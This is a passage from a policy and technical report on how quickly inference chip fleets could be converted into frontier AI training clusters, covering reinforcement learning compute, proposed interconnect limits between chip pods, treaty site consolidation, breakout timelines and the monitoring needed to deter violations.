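Finally, the owner needs sandboxes and tasks. Cursor runs its sandboxes on a platform that can start more than 500 per second in each cluster and manage hundreds of thousands at once. An inference site has no such system unless its owner already offers AI agents that run code. Good tasks are expensive. The three largest suppliers of tasks and other human-made data each take in more than $1 billion a year, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (July 2026).

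### Does a run of this kind count as frontier training?

The argument for counting reinforcement learning as frontier training is that it now produces much of the progress in frontier models. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that major improvements came from more reinforcement learning. If they are right, a rival watching only for new pretraining runs would have missed several generations of OpenAI's best models. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis called reinforcement learning the most important way to improve AI by adding computing power.

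However, a reinforcement learning run adds to an existing model and may be far smaller than the pretraining behind it. INTELLECT-3's developers used 512 H200s for two months, which included an earlier stage in which the model imitated written examples. Assuming 20 percent utilization, they used about 5e23 FLOP. This is half the 1e24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and a thousandth of the frontier run in the example. Patel and Kourabi wrote in mid-2025 that AI companies generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.

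Which answer is right for the largest models depends on reinforcement learning's share of training compute, which their developers have hardly discussed in public. The 2026 statements by SemiAnalysis are about where improvements come from and don't give this share. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 5e28 FLOP run to go to rollouts and other model-written training data. The share has almost certainly grown since mid-2025, but an estimate for today's frontier models could reasonably be anywhere from a tenth to more than half.

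The share also depends on whether one counts FLOP or chip-hours. If the trainer used every rollout, updates would account for three quarters of the FLOP, because training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Most of the chips would still be generating text, because decoding uses so little of their arithmetic speed. A limit on FLOP therefore counts less of the rollout work than a limit on chip-hours would.

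On balance, the case for counting these runs is stronger, because a state that wants warning of a more capable model has little reason to care how it was trained. A treaty could add the FLOP used for reinforcement learning to the FLOP already used to train the base model. Any substantial reinforcement learning on a frontier model would then exceed the limit from the first step, even if four fifths of the chips were in ordinary inference data centers.

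## Proposals to limit the links between inference chips

An owner whose servers already have fast links can start training within hours or days, while others must first buy and install them. Some researchers therefore propose that states slow these links so that chips can still serve models but cannot easily train a large one together.

### From fixed sets to monitored pods

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that communicate at full speed with each other but are hard to connect to any others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of limiting links to this proposal. A fixed set can be large enough to serve a model yet far too small for a frontier training run. But manufacturers would have to build the limit into new chips, so it would not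 affect the millions that companies have already installed.

Scher and Thiergart would limit the network instead of the chip, so their proposal could be used in existing data centers. They would divide a site into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod. Network equipment at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch to choose between the usual speed of about 400 gigabits per second and about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors would visit at random times, and security cameras would show whether anyone had moved a switch or changed the cables. Nobody would need to see the model's weights, its code or its users' conversations.

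The limits are meant to slow large training runs by a factor of about 100, not to prevent them. The 145-day run in the earlier example would take about 40 years. Scher and Thiergart rate such limits as highly feasible and expect them to take less than two years to develop. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on bandwidth or delay.

### The traffic of one pod

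In the earlier serving example, 16 H100s answered a hundred users with a total of 5,000 tokens per second. A pod of 128 chips contains eight such groups and produces 40,000 tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart get the same number from Meta's published figures for Llama 3, though they count tokens coming in during prefill. Each token is one entry in a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it takes 17 bits:

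40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 85 KB per second.

If the same pod helps train a trillion-weight model on 100,000 H100s, it has to send out a gradient of 2 TB and receive the average of all gradients in every 9.5-second step. Even if it sends and receives everything only once, this takes

2 TB / 9.5 seconds ≈ 210 GB per second in each direction,

or about 2.5 million times as much as serving text. A limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second leaves enough room for the text. A single exchange of gradients would take 185 days, longer than the whole run is supposed to last.

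Splitting the model's layers among pods wouldn't help much. Each token would leave the pod as a list of about 30,000 numbers, or 60 KB, so the link could carry about two tokens per second, while the example run processes 6.6 million.

The limit would also hinder ordinary serving, because loading a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 93 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow full speed at set times, such as once every 48 hours.

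The pod size is hard to choose. A pod of 128 GPUs would be too small for DeepSeek's decoding groups of 144 GPUs. This is less of a problem with newer racks of 72 GPUs, since a large model fits into one rack.

A pod can still train a model by itself when its links to other pods are capped. At 40 percent utilization, a pod of 128 H100s would need about 310 years for a run of 5e26 FLOP, but only 226 days for 1e24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Capping the links between pods is therefore a good way to prevent frontier training runs, but not to enforce a limit as low as the treaty's.

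### Images narrow the margin

Text is about the smallest output a model can produce, and Scher and Thiergart worried that a tight limit would rule out larger ones such as images, audio and video. They were unsure how to solve this, but suggested that many pods could serve only text, while pods that handle larger files get additional oversight. The limit could also apply only to data leaving a pod, so that users could still upload pictures.

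Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in July 2026 on two servers with two A100s each:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training a language model | 1 to 3 GB/s |
| Serving text | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating one image every two seconds | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | less than for images |

Video needs less bandwidth than images because each clip takes much longer to compute. Apart from loading the model at the start, everything they served stayed below their proposed limit of 1 MB per second. They conclude that image and video generation need not be an obstacle to such a limit.

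That conclusion may not hold for larger pods. Even if all four chips in the test shared the work of making images, 128 chips working at the same rate would reach peaks of about 22 MB per second, 180 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart calculated. A state would have to raise the limit for such pods, which would also allow more training traffic.

Faster chips push the limit up as well. For a pod of 72 recent GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB of text per second, 11 times as much as Scher and Thiergart's limit allows. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design by a company that develops verification technology, sets the limit higher still:

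| Proposal | Pod | Text traffic | Limit in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 125 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | server with 2 A100s | about 10 KB/s | 1 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing | rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs | 5 to 6 MB/s | 125 MB/s |

Lucid Computing counts about 4 bytes per token and triples the result to allow for encryption and other overhead. It also leaves room for users who send many images, which it expects to take 30 to 60 MB per second. The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest, which shows how little agreement there is on the right number.

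### Training methods that need less communication

The margin is much smaller for low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart assumed that such methods would let pods exchange 100 times less data 100 times less often, and chose their limit to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

Even after a 10,000-fold reduction in communication, training the trillion-weight model would require 21 MB per second for each pod. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit, the run would take almost 170 times as long as it would without the limit. Lucid Computing's limit would not slow it down.

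A single pod also has too little memory to train this model. Its 128 chips have about 10 TB in total, and training takes 16 TB. Pods would need fast links between them to divide up the optimizer state.

Lucid Computing relies heavily on this obstacle. It estimates that its design would make training a model with 60 trillion weights at least 350 times less efficient. That is about ten times as many weights as it assumes the largest current models have. Training such a model would take the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so no pod could hold a copy. The design also sends users' requests to pods at random, which makes it harder for pods to work together. The company concedes that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's largest. A trillion-weight model would need the memory of only one or two racks. The 350-fold estimate comes from an analysis that the company had an AI model produce,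 and nobody has tested it.

Scher and Thiergart call their limit illustrative. They describe the adjustment for low-communication training as "a large source of error" because it multiplies results from separate experiments on different kinds of training. The adjustment also ignores future methods. They think gradients are unlikely ever to need as little bandwidth as text, but expect that states would have to revise the limit as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on distributed training.

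Sarbakysh and Moskvin provide the only measurement. They trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, exchanging results every 500 steps. This cut the traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to around 100 GB. Transferring 100 GB at 1 MB per second would still take more than a day, so they conclude that the limit remains effective against this method. But they used four older chips and a small model, which is weak evidence for a frontier run. Scher, who helped propose the limit, also supervised the project.

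Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem, because generating rollouts is inference, which the limit is supposed to allow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication might therefore slow it very little. The paper adds that the chips would need new weights frequently, which a slow link makes difficult. The difficulty depends on the limit. At 1 megabit per second, the 5 GB of changed weights assumed earlier for Cursor's model would take 11 hours to reach a pod. With steps of 1,500 seconds, the trainer would by then be 27 steps ahead, more than any of the published systems allowed. Under Lucid Computing's limit, the same transfer would take 40 seconds.

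Experts also disagree about whether any such limit would hold against a determined state.

### How the limit changes breakout time

Cameras and inspections are meant to catch owners who secretly break the limit. They cannot stop a state from openly leaving the agreement and expelling the inspectors. In that case, the limit delays the state only by the time it takes to restore the links.

Removing the limit could take almost no time with Scher and Thiergart's equipment, because the fast network is still in place and somebody only has to move the switches. They think this flexibility may make states more willing to sign, since it lets them relax the limit if large training runs become safe. But they think it also makes the agreement very easy to abandon after a change of government or priorities, and they give the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example.

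The delay would be longer if owners had to remove the fast links between pods. Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s in about 780 pods wants to reconnect them. By the ring formula, each pod sends almost 4 TB per training step. To send that much in a tenth of the step's time, a pod needs about 84 links of 400 gigabits per second. The whole site therefore needs at least 66,000 cables, each with a transceiver at both ends, plus the switches that join them.

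If 100 workers each install 20 cables a day, the job takes 33 days, and 500 workers could finish it in a week. These rates are guesses, and testing the network would take more time. Waiting for parts could add the three to nine months estimated earlier, unless the state has stockpiled the parts or takes them from other data centers.

A treaty meant to guarantee a long breakout time would therefore have to track network equipment as well as chips. That would be difficult, because ordinary data centers use much of the same equipment. Fixed sets of chips would last longer, since a state would have to replace or rebuild the chips themselves to get around them. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that a limit intended to last for decades would have to be more permanent than one based on network equipment.

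Even a short installation job would give rivals some warning. Nothing visible changes when DeepSeek moves its servers from serving to training. But workers laying tens of thousands of cables in a monitored building would be obvious from the first day, as would a decision to expel the inspectors beforehand. A rival would then have until the end of the training run to respond, including the time needed for installation.

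### The MIRI draft would bring chips into declared sites

Interconnect limits work only on chips that inspectors know about. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would therefore require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Large data centers could stay in place under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

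Each state would have to

- submit a register of its clusters that lists the location, type and number of the chips and the links between them, and update it at least every 90 days,
- announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance, and
- keep the sites accessible, for example within 12 hours of an international airport.

Scher and colleagues expect that states could locate the large data centers within days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space and power. As an alternative, they suggest covering sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days.

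The definition of a cluster also covers chips linked between buildings. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats chips in different places as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second. It also counts chips as a cluster if they work together over slower links. This second rule is necessary because low-communication training at two sites needed only 17 gigabits per second in the earlier example.

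An international technical body would continuously monitor the chips inside the declared sites, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. It could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it correctly. It could limit the bandwidth between chips, among other restrictions. The chips would have to stay switched off if the body couldn't verify what they were doing.

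Scher and colleagues compare measurements from outside the chips to inspections under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could not enter certain former missile factories, but they could weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues think measurements from outside would probably not be enough for data centers.

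Under the draft, the states that run the agreement could also cap the number of AI chips produced each year, so that nobody could leave the agreement with a stock of chips that would shorten the time to a superintelligent AI.

### Does consolidation help or hinder a breakout?

Bringing chips together also completes some of the steps in converting them into a training cluster. If a hundred owners with 1,000 H100s each move them into one declared site, the government there has 100,000 chips in one place, with power and cooling. Meta needed up to a year to assemble a cluster of about that size.

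Scher and colleagues acknowledge a broader problem of this kind: letting AI chips exist at all may leave too little time to stop a state that breaks out. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think states can track and monitor chips well enough, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI services.

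They argue that consolidation makes a breakout harder to complete. Other states can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones and can disable them if necessary, which may deter a state from attempting a breakout. Koopmanschap and Barten add that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A state with its chips scattered across small sites might therefore start training on them before anyone had found them all.

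Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Before a breakout, consolidation helps because inspectors have fewer buildings to visit and any hidden cluster is a violation in itself. Once a state has expelled the inspectors, others can shut the site down only through sabotage, an attack, or a remote switch in the chips. The draft allows for such switches, but Scher and colleagues consider the security of current chips too weak to rely on remote control.

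The case for consolidating chips at a declared site is much stronger if the chips stay in separate pods. The government would still have to obtain and install links between the pods before it could train a frontier model there, and inspectors would know where to look for them. Without a limit on these links, the site could already be a complete training cluster, even with inspectors present.

### Prototypes and official interest in 2026

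Besides their own test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo, which used programmable network processors to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. Lucid Computing plans to have testers try to defeat its design in a trial at a partner's cluster. None of these efforts yet resembles the inspection of a working inference fleet. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's setup, the owner runs the monitoring software on its own servers, and at the lowest level of assurance the inspectors have to trust the reports.

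Other engineers want to record the traffic rather than limit it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors could later rerun a sample of the work and compare the results, which would give them better evidence of what the chips are doing. Lucid Computing points out that this requires a secure place to rerun the work and a way to protect the model's weights and users' data, so the company presents traffic limits as a first phase that states could introduce sooner.

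All of these projects come from researchers and companies rather than governments. In 2025, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed that the US government allow larger chip exports to some countries if the chips have certified security features, such as fixed sets and bandwidth limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that states could verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware.

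## How long a conversion would take

Any limit on links would have to cover a very large number of chips. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 12 million H100-equivalents were running by then if owners take two quarters to install what they buy, or 16 million if they take one. How long an owner would need to turn part of this pool into a training cluster depends on who controls the chips, how many are in one place, and which of the obstacles described earlier apply.

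### The size of the pool

The total for late 2026 is probably around 40 million. Epoch AI expected the world's computing power to roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025, which would bring the total to 36 to 48 million.

The other calculation starts from individual sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers with 15.7 GW of power for their computing equipment. The five with the most computing power average 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that rate all 99 would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites had 46 percent of the world's running AI computing power on December 3, 2026, which implies a world total of 37 million H100-equivalents. Its range for that share is 30 to 79 percent, so the world total could be from 22 to 57 million.

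H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, usually with 8-bit numbers, so they understate how well chips like the H20 serve models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out Groq's processors.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the pool at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Other companies use much of it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI lab 0.62 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or 38 to 51 percent of the computing capacity then running.

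The share of chips used to serve models is much less certain. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between inference and research and development in 2025, which would put about 870,000 H100-equivalents into serving at the end of that year. Outside the leading AI companies, many chips are used to run open-weight models or to recommend posts and advertisements to social media users. A reasonable but rough guess is that half of the world's running chips are used for inference.

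A few sites each have enough chips for a frontier run. The run times below assume that a whole site works on one 5e26 FLOP job at 40 percent utilization.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 10 days |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 14 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 18 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 19 days |
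| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 19 days |

Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Some sites may therefore contain several separate clusters, which their owners would have to connect before training a model across the whole site.

China has far less to convert. *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimates that Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips if it follows Epoch AI's usual method. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. This is around 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the cluster in the running example. To train with a million H100-equivalents, China would have to combine a large part of its stock across many sites.

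### The cases side by side

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta turned it toward frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that it had 490,000 H100-equivalents by late February 2026, about a year later. Much of that growth came from new capacity, so Prometheus is only partly a conversion. Its schedule has also slipped. In January 2026, GlobeSt reported that the site would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. Epoch AI's latest figure is 676 MW for computing equipment, or about 810 MW with cooling and other overhead at the rate Epoch AI usually assumes for such companies.

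| Case | Change | Scale | Preparation time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | servers switch from serving to training at night | up to 2,224 H800s | minutes to a few hours (estimate) | number of free servers |
| Chips built for inference | Inferentia2 runs a full training step | one chip | unknown at scale | software, network between servers |
| Meta's five data centers | H100s replace ordinary servers | 129,000 H100s | about a year at most | moving racks, building the network |
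| Prometheus | conventional site becomes an AI site | 490,000 H100-equivalents | about a year | probably power and construction |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX tries to join it to two campuses | about 500,000 GPUs | unknown, given up | reportedly latency and aging equipment |
| Distant sites | Nvidia trains across 1,000 km | about 3,000 GPUs | unknown | bandwidth |
| Reinforcement learning | rented inference clusters generate rollouts for Cursor | a model with a trillion weights | unknown | sending new weights, sandboxes |
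| Interconnect limits | a state reconnects 780 pods | 100,000 H100s | 1 to 5 weeks plus the wait for parts (calculation) | cables and transceivers |

The table has no cases between DeepSeek's conversion, which takes hours, and Meta's, which took months. Nobody has publicly converted 100,000 GPUs that were already in place, so the estimates for such a conversion have to combine parts of different cases.

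### Stages and overlaps

The schedule below is a rough estimate for a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scenario A is a campus that could train but is being used for inference. Scenario B is a fleet of ordinary GPUs in ten halls without a training network. Scenario C is a fleet that gets half of its computing power from inference-only chips. The last column marks the assumptions.

| Stage, in days | A | B | C | Basis |
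|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing services | 1 to 7 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 30 | assumption; DeepSeek needs hours |
| Waiting for network parts | – | 0 to 270 | 0 to 270 | zero if the owner has a stockpile (assumption); otherwise up to nine months, as estimated earlier |
| Installing the network | – | 26 to 131 | 26 to 131 | calculated from assumed working speeds |
| Power and cooling | 0 to 14 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 | assumption: the owner limits the chips' power and needs no new transformers |
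| Links between sites | – | 7 to 120 | 7 to 120 | existing connections or leased lines, as estimated earlier |
| Software and data | 1 to 30 | 14 to 120 | 60 to 540 | assumption |
| Testing | 2 to 30 | 14 to 60 | 30 to 180 | assumption |
| **Preparation with overlaps** | **3 to 60** | **40 to 363** | **90 to 720** | |

Most of these stages can overlap. While parts are on the way, engineers can adapt the training software on a few hundred chips, and a network operator can set up the links between sites. The owner can also keep serving users until the parts arrive, and has a strong financial reason to do so. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month.

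Other stages must happen in a fixed order. Workers can't rewire a server while it is answering requests, and engineers can't test the whole cluster until the last hall is ready. The critical path, the chain of stages that sets the total time, therefore differs between the scenarios.

**In scenario A**, the conversion time depends on software and testing. In the low case, the owner has recently trained on the same cluster and has the code and data ready. It clears the site and loads the software in a day, then tests for two days. In the high case, the owner has trained only on smaller clusters, so its engineers need a month to adapt the software and another to find faulty links and chips. A month of testing is a fairly cautious estimate, since xAI took only 19 days to go from the first rack to the first training job at Colossus 1, though that job probably used only part of the cluster.

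**In scenario B**, the network determines the pace. The 100,000 GPUs are in 12,500 servers, and each server may need eight new network cards. If every hall holds 10,000 GPUs, two layers of switches are enough for it. That takes about one cable per GPU to the first layer and another to the second, or 200,000 cables in all. Suppose a worker can fit cards into four servers a day or install 20 cables:

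- 500 workers need 6 days for the cards and 20 for the cables, or 26 days.
- 100 workers need 31 days for the cards and 100 for the cables, or 131 days.

An owner who has stockpiled parts and tests for two weeks finishes the conversion in 40 days. In the high case, the last parts arrive after nine months. If workers have done three quarters of the installation by then, they need another 33 days to finish it, followed by 60 days of testing. The total of 363 days is close to the upper limit for Meta's conversion.

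If most of the run is reinforcement learning, the owner could shorten the conversion by leaving about four fifths of the chips unmodified and using them to generate rollouts. The remaining chips would need 40,000 cables and a fifth of the cards required for a full conversion, which 500 workers could install in about five days.

An owner facing a long wait could also start training on the slow network. If that makes the run s times as long, starting at once is faster whenever

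s × run < preparation + run.

Suppose a training run would take 145 days on a rebuilt network. If preparing that network takes 363 days, training immediately on the existing one finishes sooner as long as the run takes less than 3.5 times as long. If preparation takes 40 days, that limit falls to 1.28 times. Training over ports meant for chat traffic would at least double the length of the run, so an owner with parts in stock should rebuild the network first. An owner who has to wait nine months for parts might do better to start training and improve the network hall by hall.

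**In scenario C**, software for the unusual chips takes longest. The low case assumes chips like Inferentia2, for which training software exists. Engineers adapt it in two months and test it for one. In the high case, the chips resemble Groq's, and the owner has to write a compiler for the backward pass, which takes a year and a half, plus half a year for testing. Both of these figures are guesses, because nobody is known to have tried it at scale.

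The owner doesn't have to use the inference-only chips, however. Suppose a share g of the fleet's computing power comes from GPUs. Training on the GPUs alone takes 1/g times as long, so waiting for the other chips pays only if the extra wait is shorter than

run × (1/g − 1).

If GPUs provide half the computing power and the training run takes 145 days, it is worth waiting up to 145 days after the GPUs are ready for the inference-only chips. In the low case, those chips are ready 50 days after the GPUs, so the owner should wait for them. In the high case, they take another 357 days, so the owner should leave them out of the training run or use them to generate rollouts.

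### Adding the training run

The example run of 5e26 FLOP, which takes 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, would take 14.5 days on a million. A run of 5e27 FLOP would take ten times as long on either cluster. The totals for a million H100-equivalents assume that preparation takes no longer than it does for 100,000, which would require ten times as many workers and parts, and probably better software.

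| Days from decision to finished model | Preparation | With a run of 145 days | With a run of 14.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: training-capable campus | 3 to 60 | 148 to 205 | 18 to 75 |
| B: scattered GPUs | 40 to 363 | 185 to 508 | 55 to 378 |
| C: all chips | 90 to 720 | 235 to 865 | 105 to 735 |
| C: GPUs only, prepared as in B | 40 to 363 | 330 to 653 | 69 to 392 |

Preparation takes up 2 to 29 percent of the total time in scenario A, which uses 100,000 chips, and 73 to 96 percent in scenario B, which uses a million. A run of 5e26 FLOP needs 14.5 million chip-days at 40 percent utilization, so it would take 40 days on about 360,000 H100-equivalents. If preparation also takes 40 days, it is longer than the run on any larger cluster. If preparation takes only three days, the run is longer on any cluster smaller than 4.8 million H100-equivalents, which is more than three times the size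 of Colossus 2.

The best way for a state to delay a rival depends on the size of the rival's GPU fleet. If the fleet is small, limiting the number of chips adds the most delay because it lengthens the training run. If the fleet is very large and scattered, restricting network parts could add more delay.

### Compared with building a new data center

An owner with enough time could instead move its chips into a new building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data center typically takes 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. OpenAI's first phase at Abilene took 13 months. Connecting to the grid causes much of the delay. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process in the United States, so some companies generate their own power at first. A conversion avoids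 this wait, and even one that took 363 days would take about half as long as a typical American project.

The fastest construction of a frontier data center took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site is expected to take 12 months, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The four-month record is as fast as a fairly quick conversion in scenario B, but it required an owner who could get 100,000 chips, their network and their power at once, and who had an empty factory to use. Converting a training-capable campus is faster than either project.

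Finke uses the construction times to recommend a notice period for leaving a treaty that limits training. In his example, a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data center. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to train again before the data center is ready, so Finke proposes four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

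If the outsider already had a large inference fleet, a four-month notice period could be too long. In scenario A, the outsider would finish a run of 5e26 FLOP on a million H100-equivalents after 18 to 75 days, before the member could leave. On 100,000, it would need at least 148 days, which is longer than the notice period. The slower case is more likely if non-members have much less AI capacity than members, as Finke assumes.

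### Contracts and government orders

The schedule assumes that nobody has a legal right to stop the work, but the company that wants to train often doesn't own the building, the chips or the network. As a tenant, OpenAI or Anthropic could load training software onto the chips it rents, as in scenario A. It would need the owner's consent to rewire the halls, as in scenario B. If its chips were spread across several cloud companies' data centers, it would have to negotiate with each company.

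A cloud company that wanted to convert its own chips would first have to remove its customers from them. It could wait for their contracts to expire, pay them to leave, or break the contracts and risk a lawsuit. The 90 days' notice in Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 would be longer than the whole preparation in scenario A. Lenders and investors may have a say too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some companies own chips jointly with outside investors and a cluster can serve as collateral for a loan. Lenders and investors would object less if training were expected to earn more than serving.

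A government can remove many of these delays. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain government orders before others, which could shorten the nine-month wait for network parts. Using the act to take over a running data center would be more likely to be challenged in court. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, and the country's state-owned telecom operators could quickly provide links between sites. Governments could also waive permits for new cables. But a government order can't supply parts that don't exist, and officials can't do much about software that fails with 100,000 chips.

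Governments can also slow a conversion. American companies often build data centers abroad, where the host country could refuse to let them interrupt local services or could cut off the power. A country that supplies switches and transceivers could stop exporting them. This would matter little to an owner with a stockpile, but in scenario B it could add months of preparation for an owner without one.

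### What outsiders would notice

Converting 100,000 H100-equivalents might not shut down any public services, which would be the most obvious sign of a conversion. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have freed that many by taking 11 percent of the chips that served its users. It could have made up for the loss with slower answers and tighter usage limits, which users already know from ordinary shortages. It could also have paused some experiments instead. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Taking a million H100-equivalents would have been much harder to hide, since that was more than half of all the compute OpenAI used.

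A conversion might also raise rental prices, since it takes chips off the market. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30 percent that year, mostly because AI companies wanted more chips. It would be hard to tell from prices alone whether an increase came from a secret conversion or a successful new product.

Satellite images are more useful for finding a data center than for finding out what it does. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and substations, and they use building permits to estimate how much power a site will have. An inference site already has this equipment, so nothing new appears outside in scenario A. Which companies use a site is often secret, and data centers below 100 MW may not be in Epoch AI's database.

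Scenario B leaves more traces. It puts 500 workers in ten halls, about 50 in each, for almost a month, and requires deliveries of network cards, switches and 200,000 cables. Moving the servers to one site would add hundreds of truckloads. Satellites might photograph the trucks or new trenches between buildings, but people who work at the sites or supply them would probably know earlier. An intelligence service would learn more from a source among them than from photographs.

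Orders for optical parts are a fairly weak sign of a conversion. A network for 100,000 GPUs would need up to 400,000 transceivers, though copper cables could replace many of them over short distances. The world's stock of AI computing power grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If that was around five million physical chips, the network would add only about 2 percent to a normal year's demand for transceivers. The order would stand out mainly if it went to sites that were not receiving any new chips.

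Electricity use could also change. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. A long training run might keep consumption near or above the top of that range, but a busy serving site can use about as much. To distinguish the two, a utility would learn more from fluctuations in the load than from its average, unless the operator smooths them.

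### How much monitoring a short window requires

If outside signs are unreliable, states have to decide how much monitoring to pay for. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this decision for two countries that have paused AI development. One country is six months behind the other and may secretly resume. The paper calculates how long the lagging country would need to reach the level at which the leader paused, which is also how long the leader has to respond. The paper doesn't model data centers or hardware conversion.

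In the main example, catching up takes 12.0 months. This is longer than the six-month gap because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research needs only 4.4 months.

Monitoring in the model discovers a violation at random moments, on average m times per month. The probability of a discovery within a window of w months is

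1 − e^(−mw).

Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to keeping the agreement, 3.2 to cheating successfully and 1.0 to the open race that follows a discovery. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability p of discovery satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means a probability of at least 32 percent. The necessary monitoring is then m = 0.383/w. With 12.0 months, one discovery every 31 months on average is enough. With 4.4 months, monitoring has to be about 2.7 times as intense, or one discovery every 11 to 12 months.

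Monitoring also costs money, and each country pays only as long as the agreement is worth more to it than racing. At Gan's baseline cost, this rules out agreements with a window shorter than 6.9 months. Halving the cost lowers the minimum to about 3.4 months, so an agreement would no longer be impossible from the start if the follower had equal computing power.

As a rough illustration, the breakout times estimated above can serve as windows in the same formula. In the fastest version of scenario A on a million H100-equivalents, the window is 17.5 days. Deterrence then requires one discovery every month and a half on average. A state that wants a 90 percent chance of discovering the violation in time needs about one a week. Random visits once a quarter would be far too rare, but continuous measurements inside the data center might be enough. In scenario B on 100,000 chips, the window is at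 least 185 days, and one discovery about every two and a half months would give the same chance.

The payoffs are illustrative numbers rather than estimates of what governments want. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the 36-month pause still reaches the final level of AI first, so a follower might gain less by cheating than the payoffs suggest. The main example also assumes an immediate response to a discovery. With a one-month delay, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 14.8 months instead of 18.9.

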